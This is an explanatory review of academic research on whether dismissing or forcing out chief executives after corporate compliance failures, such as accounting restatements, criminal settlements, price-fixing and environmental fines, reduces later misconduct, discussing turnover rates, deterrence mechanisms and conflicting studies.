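# Does removing senior executives after compliance failures improve later compliance?

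## What is removal after a compliance failure, and how could it change later conduct?

After a company is found to have broken the law or its own safety rules, its chief executive or other senior managers sometimes lose their jobs. The board dismisses them, they resign under pressure, or a regulator makes it impossible for them to stay. People who call for such departures usually assume that the firm will behave better afterwards, and researchers in accounting, criminology, law and management have studied whether it does. Removal can improve later compliance when the departing executive was part of the problem, or when a successor takes the opportunity to change how the firm works. It can also leave conduct unchanged, because a departure may satisfy the people pressing for reform. Studies of repeat offending reach conflicting results.

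A compliance failure here means a firm's breach of law, regulation or a binding commitment, whether intentional or not. Examples include bribing a foreign official and missing a safety test that the firm had bound itself to run. Removal means the departure of a senior executive because of such a failure, by dismissal, pressured resignation or a regulator's order. The main difficulty is establishing why an executive left. A chief executive who leaves eight months after a settlement with prosecutors may have left because of it, or may have been 64 and ready to retire.

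### Kinds of removal

The most direct kind of removal is dismissal by the board, though boards seldom announce it explicitly. *Do Heads Roll?* (Garrett, Li and Rajgopal, 2018), a study of US companies that settled federal criminal cases, explains that executives' contracts typically allow termination "for cause" after a felony conviction, gross misconduct or deliberate neglect of duties. If the chief executive took no part in the crime, the company would have to show recklessness or deliberate neglect in supervising the people who did. Companies do sometimes declare a dismissal openly, as when the railway company Norfolk Southern fired its chief executive and chief legal officer "for cause" over a consensual relationship that broke company policy, according to Compliance Week. But negligent supervision is harder to prove than a relationship, so a board has good reason to negotiate a departure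 instead.

In a negotiated resignation, the board wants the executive to leave, the executive wants to keep money and reputation, and the two sides agree on how to describe the departure. Stephen Easterbrook's exit from McDonald's in 2019 is a well-documented example, although it concerned his personal conduct and not an offence by the firm. According to the SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, McDonald's terminated him for a relationship with an employee that violated company policy, then signed a separation agreement, worth more than $40 million, that classed the termination as "without cause". He could therefore keep share awards he would otherwise have forfeited. McDonald's did not tell investors that it had used its discretion in classifying the termination this way, and the SEC held that it should have. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that this was a novel reading of the law, since companies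 had historically not disclosed the details of "without cause" firings. McDonald's later discovered further relationships and recovered the money.

The SEC's order also barred Easterbrook from serving as an officer or director for five years. Unlike other kinds of removal, a regulator's bar or disqualification still applies when the person changes employer. Some bars cover only one industry. Garrett and colleagues note that the US health department can exclude executives from federal health care programmes for anything from months to life, which effectively prevents them from continuing to run a company that depends on those programmes. Outsiders with no formal power over an executive can also press for removal. In 2006, after new misconduct came to light at the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb, the monitor appointed there by a federal prosecutor asked for the chief executive to be replaced.

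A board may also bring forward a planned retirement, so that a chief executive leaves a year or two early and nobody outside the boardroom can be sure why. The rule many researchers use to classify exits, described in *State of research* by exechange, a firm that tracks chief executives' departures, does not help much here. Researchers class an exit as forced if the press has reported a firing. Otherwise, they class it as forced only if the executive is under 60 and the announcement either gives no innocent reason, such as ill health or a new job, or describes a retirement announced less than six months ahead. A 62-year-old whom the board hurried out is therefore classed as an ordinary retiree unless a journalist finds out otherwise.

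Public records often don't show whether an executive left voluntarily or was forced out. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?* (David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) examines 1,399 departures from large US listed companies between 2017 and 2021, using exechange's score from 0 (no sign of a push) to 10 (an evident firing). The scores were spread fairly evenly across the scale. Executives who had "retired", "resigned" or "stepped down" had a range of scores, and only wording such as "terminated" or "removed" clearly indicated a forced exit.

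Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, had coders read news coverage and company filings on 4,141 departures. They recorded 2,193 voluntary retirements, 870 dismissals for job performance and 153 dismissals for personal behaviour or breaches of policy. None of their eight categories is specific to removal after a compliance failure. Such a removal could fall into any of those three, especially since the coders assumed that a departure was voluntary unless they found evidence against it. When the team compared its coding with three earlier datasets, the datasets differed on who had been dismissed in 10 to 25% of cases. One of the earlier datasets listed Phaneesh Murthy's exit from the technology company iGate as a routine succession, although iGate had fired him over sexual harassment charges. Any count of removals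 after compliance failures therefore depends a good deal on the coders' judgement.

### Five routes to later conduct

Criminologists separate two effects of a penalty. Specific deterrence is its effect on the later conduct of the person or firm that suffered it, and general deterrence is the effect of the penalty, or its threat, on people and firms that have not suffered it. When a court fines a firm, researchers can study the later conduct of the same firm that paid. Removal fits this scheme awkwardly because, when a board removes a chief executive, someone who was not penalized takes over the firm. If the firm then improves, it is probably not because a punished person learned a lesson. The departure could affect the firm's conduct in at least five other ways, one of them harmful, and each depends on a condition that can easily fail.

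The simplest way removal could change later conduct is incapacitation, meaning that the culpable person no longer holds the post and so cannot repeat the offence there. This works only if the right person leaves and the offence depended on that person. Both conditions are doubtful when the conduct began long ago. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 long-run studies of corporate offending, notes that price-fixing conspiracies can run for many years before they are discovered, with members joining and leaving along the way. The chief executive who is removed may have inherited the arrangement from a predecessor who retired in good standing. Unless a regulator also bars the executive, removal may only move the risk to another firm.

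Removal may also deter the successor, who has just seen a predecessor lose the job. For this to work, the successor must believe that the board acted because of the breach and would do so again, even in a profitable year. If the board was really reacting to a falling share price, the successor learns to keep the share price up. The successor's contract also matters. After a financial fraud, companies may use generous pay to attract a new chief executive who can restore their reputation, and Henley Business School's *Getting paid when the books are cooked* warns that doing so may inadvertently lead to higher risk.

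Executives at other firms may take note too, and here a little arithmetic is useful. Suppose an executive weighs the gain from a violation against an expected personal cost:

expected cost = p × q × L

where p is the chance that someone discovers the violation, q is the chance that the board then removes the executive, and L is what the executive loses by it. Take invented figures: a 20% chance of discovery, a 25% chance of removal after discovery and a loss of $20 million. The expected cost is $1 million, which will not deter a calculating person from a violation worth $3 million in bonuses. Real executives are not so tidy, and disgrace is hard to price, but the formula does show what negotiated exits do. A generous separation agreement shrinks L. A firing that the company presents as a retirement lowers the value of q that outsiders perceive, because executives elsewhere read the same press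 releases as the researchers do.

A new leader may also be able to change things that the old one could not or would not, such as controls, bonus schemes and the managers who ran the offending division. This requires a successor with the authority, knowledge and will to do it. Forced exits do tend to bring in new people. In the departures that Larcker, Tayan and Watts examined for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, an insider took over 89% of the time when the chief executive had left voluntarily, but only 41% of the time when there were strong signs that the chief executive had been forced out. Outsiders are less tied to the old arrangements, though they also know less about where to look for problems. Forced exits also often produce an interim chief executive, who is poorly placed to make changes such as rewriting a sales bonus plan. *The changing of the guard* (Simpson and Koper, 1997), one of the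 few direct tests, followed 43 manufacturing companies over 22 years. Kluin and colleagues report that it found less antitrust offending after changes of chief executive. This is consistent with new leaders making such changes, but equally with incapacitation or a deterred successor.

Removal could also weaken later compliance, by relieving the pressure for reform that investors, customers, regulators and the press apply after a failure. Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff (1999), in *Management Turnover and Governance Changes following the Revelation of Fraud*, list improving performance, recovering lost reputation and limiting liability as a firm's incentives to change its managers after a fraud. A firm could make progress on all of these without changing the practices that led to the fraud. Boards know that outsiders respond to such changes. Gangloff, Connelly and Shook (2015), in *Of Scapegoats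 and Signals*, found that investors reward firms for naming an outside successor after financial wrongdoing. That reward can come before the successor has changed anything, which is why critics call the departed executives scapegoats. Removal does harm in this way only if outsiders mistake the departure for reform and would otherwise have kept up the pressure.

### What the chief executive ordered, tolerated or did not know

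The chief executive's part in the failure strongly affects which of these routes is open. Schnatterly, Gangloff and Tuschke (2018), in *CEO Wrongdoing*, distinguish chief executives who commit wrongdoing from those who facilitate it. Their examples of the first are Enron, WorldCom and Tyco, whose chief executives were directly responsible for frauds worth billions of dollars. Their example of the second is Wells Fargo, where employees opened millions of fake accounts. Its chief executive took no direct part, but he had set the strategy of selling each customer more and more accounts ("eight is great") and had rewarded staff for it. In a third situation, the chief executive neither took part nor knew, and may have had no fair chance of finding out. A US company can still be criminally liable in that situation, because it is liable for what any employee, however junior, does within the job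 and at least partly for the company's benefit.

Removal is most likely to work through incapacitation and deterrence when the chief executive ordered the violation. It can deter successors and executives elsewhere because it punishes a choice that someone in their position made and that they could refuse to make. New leadership may still be needed to deal with the subordinates who carried out the orders.

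Tolerated failures are different because their causes remain after the executive leaves. If sales targets and bonuses produced the fake accounts, a new chief executive who keeps both will get more fake accounts. Later conduct therefore depends almost entirely on whether the successor uses the opportunity to change them. Deterrence can still help if boards punish tolerance itself, but an executive who expects to lose the job for having known about a problem has a reason not to ask. The relief of pressure that follows a removal is also dangerous here, because the departure of the person who set the targets looks so much like a solution.

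Incapacitation achieves nothing if the chief executive did not know about the failure, because the person removed was not the culprit. The threat of removal might still persuade executives to spend more on controls, provided that controls could have caught the problem and boards take that effort into account. If executives are removed regardless of effort, the threat gives them little incentive. A new leader may tighten controls, but the old one, alarmed by the failure, might have done the same. The remaining effect comes mostly from the reaction of outsiders, which does not always depend on proof of fault. *Connelly, Ketchen, Gangloff, Shook on investor reactions to firing CEOs* (2021) notes that shareholders demand answers from top executives even when those executives were not directly responsible.

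Outsiders often cannot tell whether executives ordered a compliance failure, tolerated it or did not know about it. Garrett and colleagues write that prosecutors typically do not report which officers knew of the misconduct, and companies typically do not publish their internal investigations. Criminal charges provide limited evidence because many cases against companies lead to no charges against individuals. Between 2001 and 2014, federal prosecutors reached 306 settlements in which they held back or dropped charges against a company on conditions. Only 104 of these led to the prosecution of any individual, and only 26 of the people charged were chief executives. Even a conviction does not always show that an officer knew of the violation, because certain federal misdemeanours do not require personal awareness. Most studies of removal therefore pool ordered, tolerated and unknown failures,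 and the average effect could be close to zero even if removal worked well in one group.

### What researchers count

Researchers have mostly judged whether a firm improved by counting further violations, restatements, and weaknesses in internal controls.

Repeat offending means a further recorded violation by a firm that the authorities have already caught once. Kluin and colleagues stress that official figures substantially undercount offending, and the figures also partly reflect what inspectors do. An inspector who finds a serious violation will return to check whether the firm has fixed it and may find more, so a firm's count can rise because it is inspected more often. The choice of measure can also reverse a result. In one set of studies that Kluin and colleagues reviewed, firms with more facilities had more violations in total but a lower rate of violation.

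Antitrust specialists disagree about what counts as a repeat offense. Some researchers count any earlier violation, wherever and whenever it took place, and attribute it to a company that later buys the offender, according to *99 Antitrust Problems*, a review of the research by the law firm Hausfeld. *Antitrust Recidivism* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, argues that true reoffending after a sanction is uncommon in the United States, and that many repeat cases involve overlapping conspiracies that companies disclose once they are already under investigation. Law firms have clients on one side or the other of such cases, but the distinction between reoffending and late disclosure matters for studies of removal, because a cartel that ended under the old chief executive and surfaced under the new one would be wrongly counted against the new one.

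A restatement is a company's correction of published accounts that contained a material error or fraud. Schnatterly and colleagues found that management scholars have used restatements more than any other measure of wrongdoing over the past two decades, usually recording only whether one occurred. Restatements are convenient to study because they are public and dated, but they include honest mistakes as well as fraud. A repeat restatement soon after a change of leadership is also ambiguous, because a conscientious newcomer who reviews the old accounts may well find more to correct.

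Control weaknesses are gaps in a company's checks on its own accounts, and US listed companies have to disclose the serious ones. They arise before a violation or a false set of accounts, and a new chief executive can influence them more directly within a year or two. But a company can report only the weaknesses that have been found, so one that starts to look properly may appear to be getting worse for a while.

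## How often do executives lose their jobs after misconduct?

Most chief executives keep their jobs after a compliance failure comes to light, but they leave more often than chief executives of similar firms. The size of the difference depends on the kind of failure, whose departures researchers count and how long they track them. Because chief executives also leave for ordinary reasons, the useful measure is how far departures exceed normal turnover. At the US listed companies that Garrett and colleagues used for comparison, about 11% of chief executives left in an average year.

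### Restatements and accounting fraud

*The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting* (Desai, Hogan and Wilkins, 2005) compares companies that announced restatements in 1997 or 1998 with companies of similar age, size and industry. Within 24 months, 60% of the restating companies had lost at least one top manager, against 35% of the matched companies. The difference remained after adjusting for performance and bankruptcy. The 25-point gap is large, but the rate at the matched companies suggests that more than half of the restating companies that lost a top manager would have lost one anyway. Because the 60% covers several posts, the risk to the chief executive alone was lower.

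Beneish, Marshall and Yang (2016), in *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms*, studied 427 cases of intentional misreporting between 1993 and 2007. In 244 of them (57%), the chief executive accountable for the false accounts kept their job. Finance chiefs kept theirs less often, with 63% leaving. The study did not compare these rates with those at a matched group of honest firms. But it counted resignations only if they were related to the restatement, so the 43% of chief executives who left is closer to a removal rate than a count of all departures would be. Boards that dismissed the chief executive did so quickly, on average two and a half months after the public announcement.

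*CEO Dismissals and Financial Restatements* (Gao, Guo and Yao, 2024) also found that restatements make dismissal more likely. It used data on S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2018 that include the reasons for each departure.

### Why the figures vary so much

Beneish and colleagues also collected turnover rates from earlier research on false accounts. They differ enormously:

| Chief executives in the sample | Share who left |
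|---|---|
| At firms that corrected innocent errors | 8% |
| Founders, at recently listed firms with accounting irregularities | 29% |
| At firms that the SEC charged with accounting fraud | 36% |
| At firms that restated in 1998–1999, within two years | 43% |
| At firms with accounting irregularities | 49% |
| Those whom the SEC named in court filings | 88% |

Severity explains much of the variation in these rates. The 8% rate for errors and the 49% rate for irregularities, meaning deliberate misstatements, both come from Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008). A sample that mixes the two can produce almost any rate in between. The 43% for 1998–1999, from Arthaud-Day and colleagues (2006), may partly reflect such a mixture.

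The 88% figure comes from Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), who studied people named by the SEC as responsible for misconduct, so the sample should contain few chief executives who knew nothing. They also followed people for longer than most researchers do, which allowed more time for departures of every kind. The figure is good evidence that chief executives rarely keep their jobs when a regulator blames them personally, but it does not show how often chief executives of offending firms lose their jobs in general.

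Then there are the null results. Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff (1999) found that companies facing fraud charges did not have significantly higher turnover among senior managers or directors. Beneish (1999), working alone, reached a similar conclusion about firms that had manipulated their earnings, although 36% of their chief executives left. That sounds like a heavy penalty until one remembers that 35% of the innocent firms in the comparison by Desai and colleagues lost a top manager within two years. (The two figures cover different posts and periods, so this is only a rough check.)

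Timing may be one reason researchers found an effect in 1997–1998 restatements but none in these older cases. Karpoff and his co-authors pointed out that a board may replace the culpable chief executive before the public hears of the fraud. A researcher who starts from whoever holds the post on the day of the announcement will then record that the board kept its chief executive, when it had already dismissed the culpable one. Beneish and colleagues found six chief executives who lost their jobs between seven and twenty months before the announcement. Six out of 427 is too few to explain much in their own sample, but the error could be larger in a study that starts from formal charges, which tend to come later than a restatement.

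Boards may also have become stricter, but the evidence is mixed. Beneish and colleagues found that turnover fell over their sample period. They cite Burks (2010), who noticed a drop after 2002 and suggested that it happened because later restatements were less serious. Gao and colleagues, whose data run to 2018, found that dismissal after a restatement had become more likely in recent years. Both findings could be right if the decline reversed sometime after 2007.

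### Prosecutions, fines and pollution

Outside accounting, Garrett and colleagues compared 109 US listed companies that settled federal criminal cases, for offences ranging from foreign bribery to pollution, with about 2,800 companies that had no such case. In the year of the settlement, 25 of the prosecuted companies changed chief executive, a rate of 23.4%. Three or more years before the settlement, the rate at the same companies had been 10.9% a year. After allowing for size, performance and general trends, the researchers estimated the increase at 10.7 percentage points. They take this to mean that roughly one board in ten is willing to dismiss its chief executive over a prosecution.

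Forced departures seem to make up most of the excess. They rose by 6.6 points, although that estimate uses data only up to 2010 and is statistically weak. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis with a randomly assigned false prosecution date for each prosecuted company. The rise disappeared, so it is tied to the real dates.

Some of these chief executives would probably have left soon anyway. Turnover was already somewhat high in the two years before the settlement, at 17.8% and 14.7%, and dropped to 8.1% and 6.7% in the two years after. Over the five years, there were about 71 departures per 100 companies, compared with about 55 at the earlier rate. By this rough count, prosecution came with one extra departure for every six companies. Even that may overstate the effect of prosecution, because the financial crisis fell in the middle of the period and could have led to both prosecutions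 and chief executive turnover.

Prosecutors charged the chief executives of only six of the 109 companies. Two of the six lost their jobs in the year of the settlement, and a third did the year after. Some of the other three may have left before the settlement.

These rates give some idea of q, the earlier formula's term for the chance of removal after discovery. For deliberate misreporting, q would be about 0.43, based on the count by Beneish and colleagues. For a company that settles a criminal case, it would be nearer 0.1 if we count only the excess departures in the settlement year. The invented example used 0.25.

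Boards seem to react more to a public penalty than to private knowledge of wrongdoing. In *Bank Misconduct, Board Diversity and CEO Turnover*, Casu, Gallo and colleagues (2022) studied 83 listed EU banks and the fines that US regulators imposed on some of them between 2009 and 2018. They chose US fines because European directors have little influence over American regulators. In the year of a fine, 23.2% of chief executives left, and 14.2% left in the year after, compared with 10.5% to 12.7% a year at banks without fines. Departures and dismissals did not increase significantly in the two years before a fine, when the researchers assumed boards learn of the investigation.

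That last result needs caution because the sample contains only 105 changes of chief executive, of which 40% were dismissals, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect during investigations. The coding may also hide an effect. Instead of applying the usual age-based rule to short-notice retirements, Casu and colleagues dropped those in which the chief executive left within six months of the announcement, to avoid labelling a voluntary exit as a dismissal. But a board that knows a fine is coming and doesn't want to discuss it publicly would be likely to arrange a quick retirement, so some of the dropped cases may have been forced exits.

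The reaction to environmental violations is smaller and more recent. Lel (2023), in *Toxic CEOs, ESG Funds as Watchdogs, and the Labor Market Outcomes*, studied what happened to chief executives of US companies after enforcement action by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 2002 and 2020. Dismissal became 1.8 percentage points more likely, on a base of 8.7%, and the effect lasted no more than a year. The 8.7% is the average rate of chief executive turnover, so the "dismissals" may include some ordinary departures. The increase is 20.6% of the base rate in this working paper. It is a similar 21.8% in the version later published in a journal, according to *Toxic CEOs*, an account from the Terry College of Business at Lel's university.

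Almost all of this effect comes from the second half of the period. The estimated effect was practically zero before 2010 and 2.6 points from 2010 onwards. Lel connects the change with the 2010 BP oil spill and the growth of funds that invest on environmental and social criteria, and he found stronger effects at companies where such funds held more of the shares. Two studies of private lawsuits between 2000 and 2007, including environmental cases, found no increase in chief executive turnover and no loss of outside directorships. The period alone could explain why their results differ from Lel's, since he also found practically no effect before 2010. Lel suggests that some private suits are frivolous, which may also be true.

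Paik, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CEO turnover after product-harm crises*, found that US companies were also more likely to replace their chief executives after recalling a dangerous product. The link was stronger when the recall was proactive and offered customers extensive remedies, which is surprising because a board might be expected to reward a chief executive for handling a recall well. Perhaps companies handle recalls this way when the hazard is serious, or perhaps the boards that insist on a thorough recall also insist on a new leader.

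### Who keeps the job

Boards dismiss founders less often than other chief executives. The 29% in the table comes from Leone and Liu (2010), and is the lowest rate reported for deliberate misreporting, according to Beneish and colleagues. In Beneish and colleagues' sample, founders made up 25% of the chief executives who lost their jobs and 43% of those who kept them. This implies that about 30% of founders lost their jobs, compared with about half of the other chief executives.

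Part of that gap comes from how Beneish and colleagues coded departures. When a founder who was both chairman and chief executive gave up the chief executive title but stayed on the board, they recorded no removal because they considered the founder still in charge. Judging from their totals, there were about 14 such cases. Counting these as departures raises the rate for founders to about 40%, still below the rate for everyone else. I think their coding is better for judging compliance, because a founder who still runs the firm has not really been removed.

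There are two common explanations for the leniency. A founder may know the business in ways an outsider could not quickly learn, and so be hard to replace. Or the founder may own so many shares that the directors cannot act against his or her wishes, which is also a possibility at AI companies still run by their founders. Leone and Liu recognised that their results fit both explanations. They also found that boards sometimes protected the chief executive by scapegoating the finance chief, which may help explain why finance chiefs leave so much more often.

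Chief executives are less likely to lose their jobs after misconduct if their firms have performed well. Beneish and colleagues compared each firm's share returns with those of its industry over the two years before the misreporting began, so the false accounts could not have inflated the returns. About 55% of chief executives in the bottom fifth lost their jobs, compared with about 26% of those in the top tenth (calculated from the published proportions). Gao and colleagues found that strong financial performance generally protects a chief executive after a restatement, and Paik and colleagues found that poorly performing firms were more likely to dismiss executives after a recall. A board that dismisses a weak performer after a scandal may already have wanted to do so.

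Boards were also more likely to remove the chief executive when a replacement was available. Beneish and colleagues treat it as a sign that another executive is ready for the top job if that person sits on the firm's board and is also a director of a different public company. About two-thirds of chief executives lost their posts at firms with such an executive, compared with about 39% at the other firms. The directors' own interests also affected the decision. Boards were 15% more likely to keep the chief executive if outside directors had sold unusually large amounts of stock in the same period as the chief executive, while the false accounts were inflating the price.

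Senior rank may also help executives keep their jobs. Garrett and colleagues cite Healy and Serafeim (2016), who found that companies discipline senior executives less severely than junior ones for misconduct. All this means that firms that remove their chief executives already differ from firms that keep them before anyone compares their later conduct.

### Pay and careers afterwards

Chief executives who keep their jobs do not seem to be penalized in other ways. Garrett and colleagues found no evidence that prosecuted companies cut the pay of chief executives they kept. They also report a spike in bonuses for these executives, but their estimates support it only weakly. The increase is statistically significant when they compare prosecuted companies with one another, including those that changed chief executive, but not for companies that kept the same one.

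Executives who lose their jobs often leave with a good deal of money. Chief executives whom prosecuted companies replaced in the settlement year were paid an average of $10.8 million that year, up from $6.0 million the year before. Salary and bonus fell, while share awards, options and "other pay" rose. Severance is the likely reason for the increase, though the data do not show it separately.

The evidence of damage to their careers is clearer. Desai and colleagues found that managers who left restating firms had poorer job prospects than managers who left the matched firms. Both groups had lost a job, so job loss alone cannot explain the difference. Lel found that chief executives who lost their posts after EPA enforcement were less likely to lead another listed company within three years than those dismissed by their boards for other reasons.

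Chief executives who keep their jobs can still lose board seats and shareholder support at other companies. Lel found that the number of seats they held on other companies' boards fell by 3% in the first year after enforcement and by 8% within three years. The average chief executive in the sample held 1.2 such seats, so the 8% drop is about a tenth of a seat per person. The share of shareholder votes against re-electing them to those boards also rose by 1.5 percentage points, from about 5%.

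## Do firms that replace their executives offend less afterwards?

No one has shown that firms reliably offend less after replacing their executives. Only four studies compare later violations with and without a change of leadership, and their results conflict. One found fewer antitrust offences after a change, one found more restatements, one found fewer restatements, and one found no significant difference. Two of the four are theses, and all four abstracts give the direction of the difference but not its size. Research on companies that repair weak accounting controls is more favourable to new leaders, although the results vary with who leaves and who arrives.

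The literature is small partly because scholars long neglected repeat offending as a subject. In *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct*, a working paper, Moore, Stuart and Pozner (2010) report that some earlier researchers had dropped repeat offenders from their samples, and others had used a previous offence only as a control variable. The only exception they found was a 1997 study by Baucus and Baucus, who concluded that the poor performance that followed a first conviction apparently did not deter firms from breaking the law again. Newer work often covers only the board's decision. *Sex, drugs, and . . . financial restatements?* (2025) and *Organizational Identity Orientation and CEO Dismissal After Corporate Misconduct* (2026) both examine why some boards dismiss the chief executive after misconduct and others don't, rather than what the firm does next.

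### How many firms offend again anyway

Any effect of removing executives has to be judged against the rate at which firms reoffend in general, which is high. In *Empirical evidence on repeat restatements* (2014), Files, Sharp and Thompson found that 38% of restating companies restated at least twice between 2002 and 2008, and 31% of those repeaters restated three or more times. Moore and colleagues found that after 642 first restatements, 190 of the firms (30%) restated again.

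The figure for China is similar, although it covers fraud only. Wang, Ashton and Jaafar (2023), in *Financial statement fraud, recidivism and punishment*, found that 32% of 1,010 official sanctions for false accounts between 2007 and 2019 were for repeat offences. So roughly one misreporting firm in three has a second recorded failure, but this figure doesn't separate firms that replaced their executives from those that didn't.

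The length of follow-up also affects how many repeat offences researchers find. Among the Chinese repeat offenders, 54% of the new sanctions came within two years of the previous one and 71% within three, while 12% came after six years or more. A researcher who follows firms for only three years would therefore miss more than a quarter of the repeat offences. The true share of late repeats is probably higher, because a firm first sanctioned in 2017 had little time to reoffend before the data ended.

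Files and colleagues could partly predict, at the time of a firm's first restatement, whether it would restate again. Firms with smaller auditors, and firms whose accounting had been poor beforehand, were more likely to do so. Firms that changed auditors between the end of the misstated period and the announcement were less likely to. This makes the effect of replacing executives harder to isolate, because a board alarmed enough to change the auditor may well replace the finance chief too, and the benefit could come from either change.

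They also found that firms often restate the same financial years more than once. These overlapping restatements were more common when managers had other difficulties, such as discontinued operations or weak internal controls. A firm that corrects its 2003 accounts in 2004 and again in 2005 may have done the first correction badly without committing a new offence. In a count of repeat restatements, it looks the same as a firm that has started misreporting again.

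### Price-fixing after a change of leaders

The oldest and most encouraging result comes from Simpson and Koper, who found that antitrust offending generally fell after changes of top management at 43 manufacturers. It made no difference whether the new leaders came from inside or outside the firm. They pooled 22 years of observations, at most 946 company-years, and so compared companies both with each other and with themselves over time.

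The same study also found that past offending predicted future offending, so some companies were persistently worse than others whoever was in charge. Companies whose chief executives had a background in finance or administration offended more than others. Companies that pursued product-dominant strategies also committed more anticompetitive acts. Some of these effects varied with how well the firm was performing. Who leads a firm therefore seems to matter, but so do its history and strategy, which a new chief executive inherits.

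The main limitation is that Simpson and Koper studied management succession in general and did not single out removals after a compliance failure. A chief executive who retired on schedule counts as a change of leadership just as much as one dismissed by the board. The drop in offending is therefore weak evidence that punishment works. It fits better with the idea that any change at the top disrupts price-fixing.

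That idea is plausible given how price-fixing works. A cartel needs managers at rival firms to agree on prices or markets and trust each other to stick to the deal. When one of them leaves, the successor has to learn of the arrangement, decide to join it and win the others' trust, and the arrangement can fail at any of these steps. Few other compliance failures depend so heavily on personal relationships outside the firm. A company that misses safety inspections because it has too few inspectors, for example, will keep missing them under a new chief executive until it hires more.

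### Restatements after a change of managers

Accounting researchers have looked specifically at departures after a known failure, which is closer to removal, and they have reached opposite results.

Dao, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Can Management Turnover Restore the Financial Statement Credibility of Restating Firms?*, used 1,485 firm-year observations (one company in one year) with restatements filed in 2004 and 2005. They compared companies that replaced the chief executive, the finance chief or both immediately afterwards with companies that kept both. The companies that had replaced a manager were more likely to restate again. They were also more likely to restate because of an SEC investigation, and they used more aggressive accounting to manage their reported earnings.

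Dao and colleagues attribute the later restatements mainly to the new management. If they are right, only a minority of the restatements can be explained by new managers cleaning up their predecessors' accounts. This is the study's strongest evidence against the idea that removing executives fixes the accounts.

Dao and colleagues give several reasons why replacing managers might make things worse. New leaders change policies and break up working relationships, which unsettles the organization. Employees worry about their jobs and status. Operating problems draw attention away from financial reporting. Investors and analysts expect quick results, and the new managers fear losing their own jobs if they disappoint them.

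Pressure for results can lead to misreporting, and one well-known method is to manipulate the estimates that go into a company's profit. Suppose a company has a new chief executive, and its customers will probably fail to pay $30 million of what they owe. The chief executive sets aside $50 million to cover the loss, reports a terrible first year and blames the predecessor. The next year, the company announces that it set aside $20 million too much and adds the excess to profit, which makes the recovery look better than it was. If the SEC later objects, the company will have to restate accounts that belong entirely to the new management's period. Dao and colleagues cite earlier research in which new executives lowered profit in the year they took over and raised it in the years that followed.

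They conclude that the change of management itself "leads to" lower-quality accounts. The comparison cannot establish this, because boards may replace managers at the companies whose accounts were already in the worst state. The SEC result has a similar weakness, since more restatements after SEC investigations could mean worse accounting or that the SEC was already watching these companies more closely.

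*Reoccurrence Of Financial Restatements*, a doctoral dissertation from Morgan State University, examined a similar question over almost the same period and reached the opposite conclusion. It took 460 earnings restatements from 2003 and 2004 and followed the companies for three years, during which 178 (39%) restated again. Companies were less likely to restate again if they had replaced the chief executive or the finance chief, moved to one of the four largest audit firms, or improved their internal controls.

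With only 460 cases, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. If half of the companies had replaced a manager, a simple comparison would need a gap of about 13 percentage points in the repeat rate to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. Either replacement was associated with a large improvement in these companies, or the result is partly due to chance.

It is also hard to tell what the new managers contributed. A company that takes a restatement seriously may replace the finance chief, hire a bigger auditor and rebuild its controls in the same year. The new finance chief may have ordered the other changes, in which case some of their effect is due to the replacement. Or the board may have ordered all the changes, and would have achieved much the same improvement if it had kept the old finance chief. The dissertation also found that the companies that avoided a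 second restatement had better share returns over the three years, as one would expect if healthier companies find it easier to keep accurate accounts.

### Violations of every kind

People who ask whether removing executives works usually have a wider range of offences in mind than restatements and price-fixing. *Meet the new boss*, a thesis in the repository of Radboud University in the Netherlands, comes closest to covering that range. It studies S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2024 and takes its violations from Violation Tracker, a database of penalties against companies in the United States. It examines dismissals of the chief executive after misconduct, while the other three studies counted changes of management more broadly.

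The thesis used a proportional hazards model, a method from medical statistics for studying how long it takes until something happens. In simplified form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β × D)

Here h(t) is the risk that a company commits a further violation at time t, given that it has not yet done so. The baseline h₀(t) is the risk for a company that kept its chief executive, and D equals 1 if the board dismissed the chief executive and 0 if it did not. The coefficient β measures the effect of dismissal on that risk. If β is zero, dismissal makes no difference. If it is −0.29, the risk at any moment is about 25% lower after a dismissal, because exp(−0.29) is about 0.75. This method has the advantage of using the timing of each violation, so a company that reoffends after six months counts differently from one that goes nine years without reoffending.

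Dismissal did not significantly reduce the risk of a further violation. The author had also predicted that outsiders and successors with ties to charities would do better than other successors, but found no support for either prediction. Connelly and colleagues (2022) had linked characteristics of successors to less misconduct. The thesis suggests that this link may not hold when the succession follows misconduct, and that dismissal signals a change that the firm then fails to make.

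That reading is possible, but a result can also fail to reach significance because there are too few cases. The standard error of β is roughly 1/√(N × p × (1 − p)), where N is the number of further violations and p is the share of companies that dismissed their chief executive. In a hypothetical sample with 500 further violations, where a tenth of companies dismissed their chief executive, the standard error would be about 0.15. If dismissal cut the risk by a quarter, such a sample would show a significant result only about half the time. The database by Gentry and colleagues contains 153 dismissals for personal behaviour or breaches of policy, which suggests that dismissals of this kind are rare. The thesis gives good reason to doubt that dismissal has a very large effect, but much weaker reason to think that it has none.

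The study is a thesis, so it has also had less scrutiny than a journal article would have. But it deserves more attention than its status suggests, because it covers the widest range of offences of the four studies, has the most recent data, and is the only one that looks at dismissals separately.

### Repairing weak controls

Any benefit from replacing executives should appear first in a company's internal controls, because a new leader can change them fairly quickly. Researchers have studied whether companies that disclose a serious weakness in their controls later fix it, and whether changing executives helps.

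Li, Phang and Ho (2019), in *CEO/CFO turnover and subsequent remediation of information technology material weaknesses*, studied weaknesses in the computer systems behind a company's accounts, such as a system that lets too many employees alter financial records. Companies that disclosed such weaknesses were more likely to lose their chief executive or finance chief. They were more likely to fix the weaknesses after a change of chief executive, but not after a change of finance chief.

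This finding is the opposite of what one might expect, because financial reporting is the finance chief's job. It also differs from earlier research on control weaknesses in general, which Li and colleagues say had linked dismissals of finance chiefs to later repair. They recommend studying the two kinds of weakness separately. A likely explanation is that repairing a computer system costs a lot of money and involves departments that do not report to the finance chief, whereas a new finance chief can fix a missing check on the accounts without help.

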